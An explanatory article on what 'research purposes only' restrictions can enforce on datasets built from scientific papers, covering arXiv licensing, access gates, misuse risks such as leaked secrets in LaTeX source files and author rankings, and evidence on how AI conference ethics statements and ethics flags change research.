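# What research-only restrictions can and cannot enforce on datasets built from scientific papers

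## What is a paper-derived dataset, and what does "for research purposes only" declare?

A paper-derived dataset takes its contents from scientific papers or related records, such as reviews, citations and source files. Its maker may have copied or extracted the contents, or generated them with a program. Researchers use such datasets to train and test language models, build tools that search or summarise the literature, and study how science develops.

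Makers often release these datasets "for research purposes only", or in similar words. A research-only restriction is any statement or term that limits a dataset to research. It may be a sentence in a paper, a clause in a contract or a condition on a request form. Even when the wording is identical, the means of enforcing it can differ greatly, depending largely on where the maker put the words and what the maker had the right to restrict.

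### What the datasets contain

The simplest kind of paper-derived dataset is the full-text corpus, which contains the text of many papers in a form that software can process. Saier, Krause and Färber (2023) built one, unarXive 2022, from arXiv, the repository where researchers (chiefly in physics, mathematics and computer science) post papers, often before peer review. They started from the papers' source files in LaTeX, the typesetting language most of these researchers use. They merged each paper's files into one, converted it into structured text, and matched its references against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. The dataset contains 1,881,346 papers and about 63 million references, 44.4% of which they linked to OpenAlex.

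A citation graph mainly records which papers cite which others. Each paper is a point, and each citation is a line from one point to another. The widely used ogbn-arxiv, the citation network of computer science papers on arXiv, is a standard benchmark for machine-learning methods that work on networks.

Other makers extract or generate something new from the text. *SciMDR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produced 304,461 question-and-answer pairs for training models to read scientific documents, using 9,847 computer science papers from arXiv and 9,273 articles from the journal *Nature Communications*. The pipeline gave a language model the text around a figure or table, without the image, and had it break the text into separate claims. The model then received the image, checked each claim against it, and wrote a question, an answer and the reasoning connecting them. The resulting questions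 are new text about findings taken from the papers.

A related kind of dataset contains facts or statements extracted from papers. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) describes six datasets of biomedical records that a system of AI agents extracted from a corpus of 22.5 million papers. The records include verbatim supporting passages where these are short enough to count as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026), Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues collected 72,070 statements proposing future work, taken from 23,113 papers on natural language processing.

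Peer-review records describe how papers were judged more than what they contain. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) archives review scores from many AI conferences. One of these is ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. ICLR's official site overwrites old scores while reviewers and authors are still discussing the papers, so Paper Copilot's scripts save dated snapshots that preserve the earlier scores.

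The last type of material is the source files, which include whatever the authors left in them, such as comments to one another, to-do lists and abandoned paragraphs. None of this appears in the finished PDF. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) reviews three security studies of arXiv's source files, one of which covered 600,000 submissions and another the entire corpus. The privacy problems with these files start because many authors do not know that they are public.

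### How makers obtain the papers, and on what terms

Companies can download arXiv papers in bulk by the same routes as universities. arXiv offers its PDFs and source files through Amazon's S3 storage service, where the downloader pays Amazon for the transfer, and also offers PDFs through the data-science site Kaggle. According to arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview* page, commercial projects do not currently have to sign a memorandum of understanding. A research-only restriction on a dataset built from arXiv therefore cannot keep the underlying papers from a company. At most, it can cover the selection, cleaning, questions and labels that the dataset's maker added.

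Easy access to the files does not include permission to republish them. An author who submits a paper grants arXiv a licence that is, in the words Pennekamp and colleagues quote, "perpetual" and "irrevocable". An author who later regrets a submission can add a corrected version, but the earlier one normally stays up. The author may also grant rights to everyone else, and the terms of that separate grant depend on which of the available licences the author chose.

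Wang and Zhang, in *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure*, describe the licences authors can choose from on arXiv. The Creative Commons Attribution licence, CC BY, lets anyone redistribute, adapt and sell the work if they credit the author. CC BY-SA also requires adapted works to carry the same licence. Two other options forbid commercial use, and one of these also forbids derivative works. CC0 gives up the author's rights as far as the law allows. arXiv's own non-exclusive licence allows arXiv to distribute the paper but gives third parties no direct right to reuse it. In 2019, authors chose arXiv's licence for 92.1% of submissions and CC BY for 3.4%.

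The proportions have since changed because arXiv reordered its licence menu. On 9 November 2020 it moved CC BY to the most prominent standard position and its own licence, which had been first, to the bottom. Wang and Zhang compared papers first posted within 90 days on either side of that date, and estimate that the share under CC BY or CC BY-SA rose by 27.8 percentage points from a base of 5.8%. They included only papers with a single version, because arXiv's public metadata list one licence per paper, with no history of the licence for each version. Anyone using these metadata to assemble a dataset faces the same limitation.

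So a large sample of arXiv papers will nearly always have mixed licences, which dataset makers have handled in different ways. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus for training language models, takes only the arXiv papers under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0. That rule excludes a lot of material. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) estimates that about 15% of arXiv papers have permissive enough licences, while Saier and colleagues, working with papers up to the end of 2022, could openly release only 9% of theirs. The new licence menu may explain part of the difference, though the two projects may not have counted the same licences. *Self-Driving Datasets* published the extracted records but not the corpus, because the terms under which the papers were obtained did not allow their release. Instead, it offers outsiders a hosted service that runs over the full collection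 without giving them a copy.

Sources other than arXiv have their own conditions. Yang and colleagues use a public interface for conferences that publish reviews, and conference websites for lists of accepted papers. Where a conference keeps its reviews closed, they ask authors to submit their scores voluntarily. Each contributor chooses whether their anonymised scores are shown individually or only included in anonymous totals. Of 1,860 authors who answered their 2025 questionnaire, 59.9% agreed to a public release of anonymised scores, so about two in five did not. These permissions come from the papers' authors, not from the reviewers.

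### Two senses of misuse

Ethics discussions of datasets often use the term "dual use" for data or methods that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Yang and colleagues apply it to the possibility that employers will use review scores to judge job candidates, especially people early in their careers. The example is fair, but it combines two worries that are better kept apart. Somebody may do harm with the data, or somebody may use it outside the purpose for which its maker released it.

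An employer who uses a research-only dataset to screen applicants by their review scores violates the restriction and harms the applicants. A company that trains a literature-search tool for hospital librarians on the same dataset also leaves the permitted purpose, but it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. A sociologist who publishes a ranking of named doctoral students by the scores their papers received is doing research on any ordinary understanding of the word, and so complies with the restriction. Yet the students may suffer much the same damage as they would from the employer.

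Restricting a dataset to "research" separates people and activities without reference to harm. CORE, a service that aggregates the full text of open-access papers, offers a possible free licence to individuals and public research organisations. Its *Terms & Conditions* set apart uses that might earn money now or later, uses that would serve only a restricted group such as the user's own organisation, and uses that resemble CORE's existing services. These are sensible commercial boundaries, but a harmful project at a public university could fall inside them, while a harmless start-up would probably fall outside. A dataset maker who writes "research only" to prevent harm is therefore using a loose proxy. The phrase will exclude some of the people the maker worries about, along with many the maker would have no reason to refuse.

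### Five places to declare a purpose

A dataset's maker can state the permitted purpose in the paper's ethics statement or in an intended-use statement, both of which describe what the maker wants. The maker can also state it in a licence, which gives permission; in a data use agreement, which records the user's promise; or at an access gate, which controls who receives the data.

| Place | Who makes the statement | Whom it addresses | What can follow a breach |
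|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | The authors of the paper | Peer reviewers and readers of the paper | Criticism; the statement alone supplies no remedy |
| Intended-use statement | The dataset's maker, in the paper or documentation | Anyone thinking of using the dataset | Criticism; sometimes evidence of what the maker meant elsewhere |
| Licence | Whoever holds copyright or a similar right | Anyone who copies or adapts the material | Loss of the permission, and possibly a claim for infringement |
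| Data use agreement | The provider and an identified recipient, who accepts the terms | That recipient | A claim for breach of contract, or an end to access |
| Access gate | The maker or the repository | People who request the data | Refusal beforehand; afterwards, no further access |

Whether any of these legally binds a given user is a separate question, and for the licence and the agreement, the answer depends on details the table leaves out.

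Most of the declarations in the examples above are of the two weaker sorts. Yang and colleagues promise "prominent guidelines" on their website that strongly discourage the use of their data in hiring and promotion. Boriceanu and colleagues write in their ethics section that no one should use their author-level results for evaluation, hiring or funding. Both requests are clear, but an employer who used the data for hiring anyway would not be breaking any agreement and might never have seen the request. People who reuse a dataset also don't have to repeat its cautions in their own papers or add new ones. Pennekamp and colleagues looked at 35 papers that use ogbn-arxiv and found that most had no ethics section.

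An intended-use statement also needs an author. Researchers have proposed standard forms for such statements, such as the datasheet, in which a dataset's creator records its origin, contents and intended use. But Pennekamp and colleagues point out that these forms are designed for a curated object with an identifiable creator. The collection of source files on arXiv has no such creator. It grew out of millions of separate submissions, and nobody released it as a dataset with a stated purpose.

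Licences reach further, since they concern what people may copy, but they fit the phrase "research only" badly. The standard Creative Commons licences distinguish commercial from non-commercial use and have no category for research. A non-commercial licence would allow many uses that are not research, such as a hobbyist's website, and could exclude research done inside a company for profit. The maker of a dataset can also license only the rights they hold, and the rights in the papers' original text generally belong to authors or publishers. According to arXiv's help page *Reuse Requests*, whether one may reuse a figure from a paper depends on that paper's licence.

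On the sites where people download datasets, most of this is reduced to a short label. The page for iaadlab's *ACL & NeurIPS Future Work Dataset* on the hosting site Hugging Face has the tag "cc-by-4.0" above a description of tables in which each row is a conference paper and each column is a section of that paper. A visitor who looks only at the tag will conclude that commercial use is fine with attribution. The tag cannot include a research purpose or differences between the papers' licences.

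Unlike all of these, a data use agreement is made with a known person. Such agreements seem to be uncommon among large suppliers of papers. arXiv doesn't require a signature, while CORE comes closer to such an agreement by restricting who may have a free licence and for what.

An access gate requires people to state their purpose before they can download a dataset. Saier and colleagues use one for unarXive 2022 because they could not release all of it openly. Anyone can download the open subset of 165,000 papers, but the full set is under restricted access on Zenodo, a research data repository, where the makers can grant a request if the intended use accords with the licence terms. The person reviewing a request can refuse it, but has to rely on what the applicant reports, and the gate cannot control how the applicant uses the files after downloading them.

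### A hypothetical dataset

A maker can use more than one of these places, and nothing requires the statements in them to match. Later sections return to the following hypothetical example.

In this invented example, a university team collects several thousand papers from arXiv. Some are under CC BY, some under a licence that forbids commercial use, and the rest under arXiv's own non-exclusive licence. The team uses a language model to extract 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from the papers. The resulting dataset resembles a smaller *SciMDR* in form, but the details of the example do not describe *SciMDR*.

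In the paper that introduces the dataset, the team writes that the data is for research purposes only and acknowledges in the ethics statement that others might misuse it. A team member then uploads the files to a public hosting site and selects a CC BY licence, perhaps because it is the familiar choice for open science. The dataset's page does not repeat the research-only restriction. Anyone can download the files without giving a name, accepting an agreement or stating a purpose. An engineer at a company that sells a research assistant sees the CC BY tag and downloads them without ever opening the paper.

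## What harm could a dataset made from published papers do?

The best argument that such a dataset could do no harm is that the papers are already public. Anyone who can download a dataset built from arXiv could have downloaded the papers instead. A patient person with bad intentions will do that, whatever the dataset's page says.

This objection is close to right for a dataset that only copies papers, but most paper-derived datasets are more than copies. The useful comparison is between what someone could do with the dataset and what they could do, with similar effort and skill, from the papers alone.

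### What compilation changes

Compiling papers into a dataset makes sensitive material in them easier to find. Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, searched the source files of 100,000 arXiv submissions for passwords, private links and confidential remarks. The download cost $37. A laptop ran more than 150 million pattern searches in about 66 minutes, and a language model then read the comments that authors had left in the files in a little over five hours for about $50. At the same rate, searching all 2.7 million submissions with source files would cost about $2,400.

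These figures show that a secret among millions of files is not safe merely because nobody has looked for it yet. They also support the objection that withholding a compilation achieves little if a stranger can rebuild it so cheaply. A dataset adds the most where rebuilding it would take expert judgment and not just computing time.

Labels often need that judgment, and they can contain information that none of the published papers contains. When Boriceanu and colleagues mark a proposal for future work as "addressed", they are comparing two papers that may not mention each other. Putting results in a common format has a similar effect, because a program can then sort, compare or learn from all of them at once, even if they came from dozens of files with different layouts.

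Compiling papers can also create a profile of a single person. arXiv papers carry their authors' real names, so a dataset can bring together one researcher's review scores, unfinished ideas and careless comments from twenty papers. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.2% of Twitter users did not know that researchers study tweets. Respondents were much less comfortable when asked about a person's whole history than about isolated posts. The figures may not apply to academics, who want readers in a way that many Twitter users do not, but academics probably also dislike being profiled.

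Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the context in which people shared it, not just on whether it is public or secret. Pennekamp and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that researchers should treat public availability as the start of ethical reasoning and ask how far their own work will make exposed information easier to find, attribute or use.

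### Measurements of viral proteins

In biology, the worry is physical harm. *ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) brings together 79 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viral proteins, covering 552,065 mutated sequences. It also includes data on antibodies against influenza and on the mutations that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The collection is a benchmark for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. It is meant to help with vaccines. Manufacturers have about six months to produce and release a vaccine after the World Health Organization recommends strains, so earlier warning of how a virus will evolve would help them a lot.

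In their impact statement, Zhou and colleagues concede that someone could use an accurate forecast of successful mutations to help design a virus that spreads more easily between people or escapes their immunity. They answer that they test only existing models and introduce no new ability to generate sequences. That is a fair reply, but it leaves out the benchmark's main product, a ranking of those models. A vaccine designer or a wrongdoer could use the ranking to decide which public model to trust, which neither could have done with any of the original laboratory papers.

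The extra danger from this dataset is probably modest. Earlier collections already held 24 and 45 sets of measurements on viruses, so other teams had done part of the compiling. Zhou and colleagues also intend the scores to help laboratories choose what to test, not to replace the tests, and a wrongdoer would still have to do the same laboratory work. But the possible harm is so large that even a modest addition deserves an explicit argument.

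The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors what safeguards accompany any data or models with a high risk of misuse. Zhou and colleagues answered "N/A", which under the conference's guidelines means that the paper poses no such risk. They explained that they release no new models, that the measurements come from published literature, and that GISAID, the database behind the pandemic data, has its own access agreement. The second reason is the "already public" objection. Yet elsewhere on the checklist they write that the dual-use risk "motivates responsible access to benchmark data", although anyone can download the data and code from GitHub. Some biological repositories do grade access by risk. The paper describes a possible misuse but reports no actual one.

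### What curated text might teach a model

A well-organised collection could also serve as training data, and a model trained on it might learn dangerous things it would not have learned elsewhere. To measure this, a researcher would train the same model twice, once with the collection and once without it, and give both versions the same hazardous tasks. Zhou and colleagues instead compared finished models that differ in design, size and training data all at once. They suggest that the leading model may be ahead partly because its training corpus was broader, but they did not isolate that factor.

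One relevant precaution was that they left a newer model out of the main comparison, because its training data ran past their cut-off date and might have included some of the answers. This precaution makes sense only if training on such data could raise a model's score. It doesn't show how much the score would rise, or whether the increase would reflect real ability or recall.

Any figure for how much curated scientific text adds to a model's hazardous knowledge would be a guess without a comparison of models trained with and without that text. A model already trained on the papers has less to gain from a dataset made from them. But training sets such as *SciMDR* include written questions, answers and chains of reasoning, presumably because their makers expect a model to learn more from these than from raw pages. If they are right about computer science, it is hard to see why the advantage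 would disappear in dangerous subjects.

A dataset's subject matters more than its format, though. In the invented example of the university team, 50,000 question-and-answer pairs about graph algorithms would teach a model nothing about pathogens, but the same number from a narrow part of virology would need much closer review, even if both datasets carried the same restriction, such as "for research purposes only".

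### Secrets in source files

*Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of arXiv submissions with source files exposed hidden material in the form of unneeded files, metadata or leftover comments. The study covered all 2.7 million such submissions up to the end of 2025. The figure excludes anything that appeared in more than two submissions, since that probably came from a shared template.

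Most of the material is dull, such as abandoned paragraphs, table code and the dates when files were saved. But after checking by hand, the team counted 265 access tokens for online services, 171 passwords and four private cryptographic keys. It also found 1,119 Google Docs links that let a stranger read a document and 699 that let a stranger edit one. At least 200 cases exposed sensitive content such as reviews and meeting minutes. Files in 7,326 submissions revealed GPS locations.

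The other two audits are smaller but had similar findings. The language model that Dubniczky and colleagues used flagged 9,926 of their 100,000 papers, mostly for personal information, peer-review material and disputes between co-authors. They checked every detected password by hand and confirmed 47 cases, but they checked only about a tenth of the personal, peer-review and dispute findings, so the 9,926 figure is much less certain. Apruzzese and Fass, whose study Pennekamp and colleagues summarise, found that 27% of the data uploaded with 600,000 submissions was unnecessary for producing the papers.

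Many authors who uploaded these files did not understand what they were making public. Pennekamp and colleagues wrote to 2,660 authors about serious leaks, and 112 completed a survey. Only 41% of those said they had known that the files were public and what this implied. That percentage is a rough guide at best, because people who have just been warned about a leak are not a random sample. The concern is stronger for study participants, because in 18 cases the links led to survey data about them. They had not submitted a paper to arXiv, and an author's decision to publish does not mean that they agreed to it.

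There is good evidence of the leaks, but it is less clear whether anyone has exploited them. In May 2025 Pennekamp and colleagues planted decoy links in an otherwise ordinary submission, some visible in the PDF and others only in the source files. By the time of their paper, in April 2026, visitors had followed only the links in the PDF. The test therefore found no evidence of exploitation, but it used only one submission and would miss anyone who collected passwords without opening links.

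### Four dilemmas for researchers

A list of these leaks would be far more dangerous than the archive they are scattered across, and the researchers who study the problem are best placed to make one. Pennekamp and colleagues derive four dilemmas from the choices the three teams made.

- **Sensitivity against counting.** Researchers cannot say how much sensitive material an archive exposes without reading some of it. Two teams opened a small sample of linked documents to see what was in them. Dubniczky and colleagues checked only whether the links worked.
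- **Validation against overreporting.** Trying a leaked password would show whether it was real and so reduce false alarms. It would also mean entering somebody's account without consent, and none of the three teams did it.
- **Scale against resources.** Nobody can read millions of comments, so programs have to do most of the work, and programs miss context. The ethics paper imagines a comment that reads "we fudged certain numbers". It might be a confession, a joke or a note on a draft that the authors later corrected, and it does not reveal which of them wrote it.
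- **Awareness against attention.** A warning lets an author cancel a password or close a link. It cannot remove an embarrassing comment, because arXiv keeps the old versions, so some authors will learn of a problem they can do nothing about. Publicity may also send other people looking.

The last of these has already caused some confusion. Seven authors told Pennekamp and colleagues that they had uploaded a cleaned version after the warning, without realising that the old files would stay available. Still, 57% of survey respondents called the warning very helpful, which suggests it was worth sending, at least to people who could fix something.

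The teams also disagreed about which tools to release. Pennekamp and colleagues released a program that cleans source files but kept their analysis code private so that others could not use it to find vulnerable papers. Dubniczky and colleagues published their search tools, though they chose papers at random and anonymised the results to stop readers tracing them. Pennekamp's team says that Dubniczky's team made no responsible disclosure, the security field's term for privately alerting those affected. But Dubniczky's team describes notifying arXiv on 12 December 2025 and, where possible, contacting authors whose papers had critical leaks. Pennekamp's team may have read an earlier version of the paper.

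All three audits are plainly research, so a research-only restriction on arXiv's source files would have permitted them. It would also have permitted a fourth audit that published the leaks in a searchable table with the authors' names.

### Imitating a scholar

A body of papers also records how its author thinks. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) tried to reproduce the reasoning of two established scholars in the humanities and social sciences from their published work alone. They analysed about 1,742 pages by one scholar and 35 papers, chapters and longer works by the other. They extracted recurring features, such as favourite concepts, standards of judgment and habitual ways of arguing, and turned them into structured instructions for a general-purpose language model, without retraining it.

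The resulting bots reviewed papers, supervised doctoral work, wrote lectures and debated on panels. Three senior academics assessed the bots. In every report on reviewing and supervision, they judged that the work met the expected standard, and overall they placed both bots at or above Senior Lecturer in the Australian system, roughly a tenured associate professor in the United States. The lectures drew more reservations, such as the lack of a question-and-answer session. Ten research students also gave high marks, but they came from one author's disciplinary network, and their scores were so close to the top of the scale that the averages mean little.

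This evidence covers two scholars in a single subfield, and Deng and Liu call it an existence proof. The experts' marks compare the bots with academic standards, so the marks alone don't show how much the extracted material added to what the model could already do. The differences between the bots are better evidence on that point. Assessors found one stronger at keeping concepts within their boundaries and the other at turning ideas into research designs, in line with the scholars they were modeled on. Each bot also kept its main commitments when the researchers reversed the order of speaking in a debate. A generic academic style would not explain either result very well.

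Deng and Liu partly accept the "already public" objection, and find it alarming. They think publishing itself creates the exposure, because journals and peer review reward scholars for reasoning consistently from one text to the next, and libraries then make the texts available to everyone. Students have always learned to think like the authors they read, and most authors probably hope they will, but a student needs years to do it and becomes a different scholar in the process. A file of instructions works at once for anyone with access to a capable model, and its owner can use it in the scholar's place.

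Deng and Liu have shown in a test that a bot can imitate scholars, but that such bots will replace scholars is only a forecast. Because of that forecast, they call for rules on disclosure, consent, compensation and deployment while institutions can still decide against using the bots. A research-only restriction would make more sense here than it does for leaked secrets, because it would allow the experiment but prohibit the use they fear, such as a university renting the bot as a cheap supervisor.

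### Scoring researchers

A committee can harm researchers' careers by using a dataset's numbers to judge them, even without a leak or a sophisticated model. Boriceanu and colleagues built their dataset to describe how research directions develop, and they ask that nobody use the author-level results to judge people. Yet their appendix ranks researchers by name. One table lists the eight authors whose proposals other people most often took up, and another lists the eight whose papers took up the most proposals by others. Boriceanu and colleagues warn beside the tables that these rankings do not measure quality.

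In the second table, the eight authors' totals all lie between 1,031 and 1,206 proposals, although the number of papers behind them ranges from 8 to 315. Nobody carries out 1,042 separate proposals in eight papers. More likely, a few papers matched a great many loosely worded proposals, and every co-author received credit for the matches.

The underlying labels are also unreliable. A language model labelled each proposal by whether a later paper had addressed it. When two people repeated the exercise on 200 cases, their agreement with each other was only fair (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the stricter person's standard, 27% of the model's positive labels were wrong. Boriceanu and colleagues therefore treat their main finding, that later work addressed half of all proposals, as approximate, and give about 37% as a cautious alternative. Readers can allow for that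 much error in a trend across thousands of papers, but it could decide who gets an interview if the labels are used to score individual candidates.

Some of the distortion would also consistently disadvantage the same people. Later papers took up 62.5% of proposals in the most successful research theme but only 37.3% of those on defending systems against adversarial attacks, so a specialist in adversarial defense would look less influential because of their field. Early-career researchers would also score badly, because their papers are mostly recent and proposals from 2024 and 2025 have had little time to attract follow-up.

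Boriceanu and colleagues report no case of anyone using the rankings this way, so this harm too is foreseen but not observed. It would be easy to do, though, because the tables are printed in the paper. A committee could copy a candidate's figures from the PDF without downloading the dataset or seeing its terms.

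## What do ethics statements change in AI research?

Boriceanu and colleagues put their warning about author-level results in an ethics section near the end of the paper, where AI researchers usually put such warnings. In the same section, they promise to publish documentation on label quality, known errors and appropriate uses.

An ethics statement, also called a broader impact statement, could affect both the authors, who have to think about harm to write it, and the people who later use the data. Studies of ethics statements deal almost entirely with the authors.

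### How conferences came to ask for them

In AI, the pressure to write ethics statements has come mainly from conferences, where the field publishes much of its work. NeurIPS first required a broader impact statement in 2020 and did not count it towards the page limit. The rules left its purpose unclear. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, whereas the call for papers allowed rejection for "ethical considerations". An author could reasonably wonder whether writing frankly about misuse would help or hurt the paper's chances of acceptance.

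Most authors kept their ethics statements short. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports an average length of 169 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

NeurIPS dropped the requirement after a year. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), the conference instead encouraged authors to write about negative impacts, gave them ethics guidelines and a checklist, and made clear that it could reject papers on ethical grounds after a separate ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ethics reviews that year ended in several conditional acceptances and one such rejection.

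NeurIPS (2021) said its checklist was meant to get authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses and possible harms of their work without spending much time on it. The NeurIPS (2021) guidelines also asked authors to consider how to mitigate any risks they found. NeurIPS (2023) later adopted a Code of Ethics, which covers how researchers treat data and people as well as the possible consequences of their work.

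### What authors have to answer now

NeurIPS (2026) requires papers to include a checklist and rejects, without review, any that don't. It does not require a section titled "broader impacts". Authors answer the checklist's sixteen questions with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. In general, a "No" or "N/A" is not grounds for rejection.

The question on broader impacts is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Under the guidelines beneath it, authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works properly, gives wrong results, or is misused. But they need to raise a misuse only if their work leads to it fairly directly. For example, a paper that improves an image generator should mention deepfakes, but one that introduces a general training algorithm need not.

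Under "Safeguards" in its guidelines, NeurIPS asks what authors have done to ensure "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as scraped datasets. It suggests usage rules or access restrictions, acknowledges that many papers need neither, and asks for "a best faith effort".

Authors decide for themselves whether their data is risky enough for the question to apply. For the benchmark of viral proteins, the answer was "N/A", although the paper's impact statement described a possible misuse. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, has a similar mismatch in its completed checklist. In one answer, it reports that the work uses "only publicly available data" and that no negative societal impacts were identified. In the next, it names two, citation farming to game the system and too much reliance on automated scores. Both concerns are reasonable,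 and the earlier answer seems to have been rushed to finish the form.

Other conferences have different requirements. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, still requires an impact statement, but authors whose work has familiar implications may copy a two-sentence version that ICML provides. It acknowledges many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". A maker of a full-text corpus should not rely on this version, because ICML tells authors on its *Research Ethics* page that if they use datasets containing copyrighted material, they should address this in their statement. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement about the use of AI tools and only recommends one about ethics, but authors must read and acknowledge a code of ethics when they submit.

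The review process behind these forms has limited powers. At NeurIPS and ICML, an ordinary reviewer can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on it but cannot reject it. The conference's chairs can reject it in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. By then, researchers submitting a dataset paper have normally collected the data and may have posted it online.

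### What a statement might accomplish

The most ambitious hope for an ethics statement is that writing it will make authors reflect early enough to change the project. A statement can also inform readers, including anyone thinking of using the dataset. The main conferences on language technology now publish authors' completed responsible NLP checklists with the papers, a change that ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Informing readers was part of the appeal of this change.

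Authors may write an ethics statement to get past reviewers. They may also want a record of their intentions in case someone later disputes a use of the data, though the record's legal weight is a separate question. They can also use the statement to commit to safeguards, such as removing names or reviewing access requests.

The aims of an ethics statement can conflict. An author trying to satisfy a reviewer has a reason to sound reassuring, while a reader deciding whether to trust a dataset needs to know its faults. A statement can also record its author's intent accurately even if the author gave it little thought. Evidence that statements do poorly on one aim therefore doesn't show that they do poorly on the others, so it helps to check which aim each study measured.

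### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the research itself. They followed papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that were not accepted, to see what the authors did once those reviewers no longer had power over them. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release those of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

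The team collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the submissions for ethics review. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a great deal. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often send a rejected paper elsewhere under a new title, with a different abstract or extra co-authors, so matching titles alone would have missed many resubmissions. The team instead searched OpenAlex using title variants, surnames and distinctive terms, which produced 6,618 candidates. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

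They then found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. "Methods" here means data, models, evaluations and experimental design, and "procedures" means things like consent, oversight, access and release.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical: claims, limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
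| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors left the concern unaddressed or changed only the paper's text. In the other 76 (17%), they changed a method or procedure. Under this scheme, adding "for research purposes only" to a paper in response to a worry about misuse would count as a rhetorical change, while moving the files behind an access gate would count as a change in procedure.

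To explain the numbers, the team read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version of the paper. They had little reason to think the criticism had led to their rejection. In most of these cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised it, and in at least one case that reviewer scored the paper higher than the reviewers who had no ethical objection.

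The team also invited 25 researchers to talk, and three accepted. One described resubmissions as "mostly similar", with new tables and metrics. Another accepted several concerns as fair but thought the main criticism was about presentation, and called peer review "really about an editorial process". The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results mostly unchanged, and thought of review as close to a coin flip. Three people are too few to represent the field, but none of them described review of any kind, ethics or otherwise, as a reason to take their research in another direction.

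The study has no comparison group, and authors may change their methods just as rarely after a technical objection. If so, the 17% would reflect how people resubmit rejected papers and would be weak evidence about ethics in particular.

Some of the study's limits make the figure look too low. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that if a flag persuaded authors to abandon a project, there was no resubmission to count. They also left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes while the reviewers still had leverage. A flag can also be mistaken, in which case changing nothing may be the right response. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* say that a substantial number of flags there concern only a missing section or a badly completed checklist, which does not justify a full ethics review.

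Other limits could bias the figure in the opposite direction. Comparing two versions shows that authors changed something but not why, and they may have added a safety test or narrowed a dataset for other reasons. In six of the 25 cases that the team read closely, the relevant practice had existed before the flag. The four coders met regularly to keep their labels consistent but do not report how often they agreed, and rhetorical changes must sometimes have been hard to distinguish from procedural ones.

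The study supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that authors of rejected papers usually continue the same research. It also concerns objections from other people, not the effect of writing one's own ethics statement. Few authors who ignore a reviewer's objection seem likely to change a project because of a paragraph they wrote themselves. But authors who changed a project before submitting, for example by deleting a risky file, might never have been flagged.

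### What authors write

An ethics statement that leaves the research unchanged could still tell readers something useful. Some of the evidence on this comes from other fields. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 prominent papers on generating music with AI. Thirteen had some form of ethics statement, with a median length of 147 words.

The best of these ethics statements, by Thickstun and colleagues, ran to 1,576 words. They wrote that they were certain that music models could plagiarise, and cited work on models that memorise text and images. They also explained that a model trained on mostly Western music will tend to complete a piece according to Western rules of composition. A musician could use that information when deciding whether the model suits a project.

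Weaker statements mentioned bias in the training data without saying what kind, or assured the reader that the data was legal. One team collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify. It disclosed this and released its collection code, which is more than many teams do, but it used its ethics statement to argue that copyright law exempted it. Barnett and colleagues think many of these statements defend the work against criticism in advance instead of discussing its possible harms.

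Only two of the thirteen statements discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 statements that engaged with ethics in papers from the 2024 conference of ISMIR, a society for research on music and computing. Twenty of the 25 prominent papers had an author from industry, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because a sentence that helps users understand the legal risk might also give a claimant evidence.

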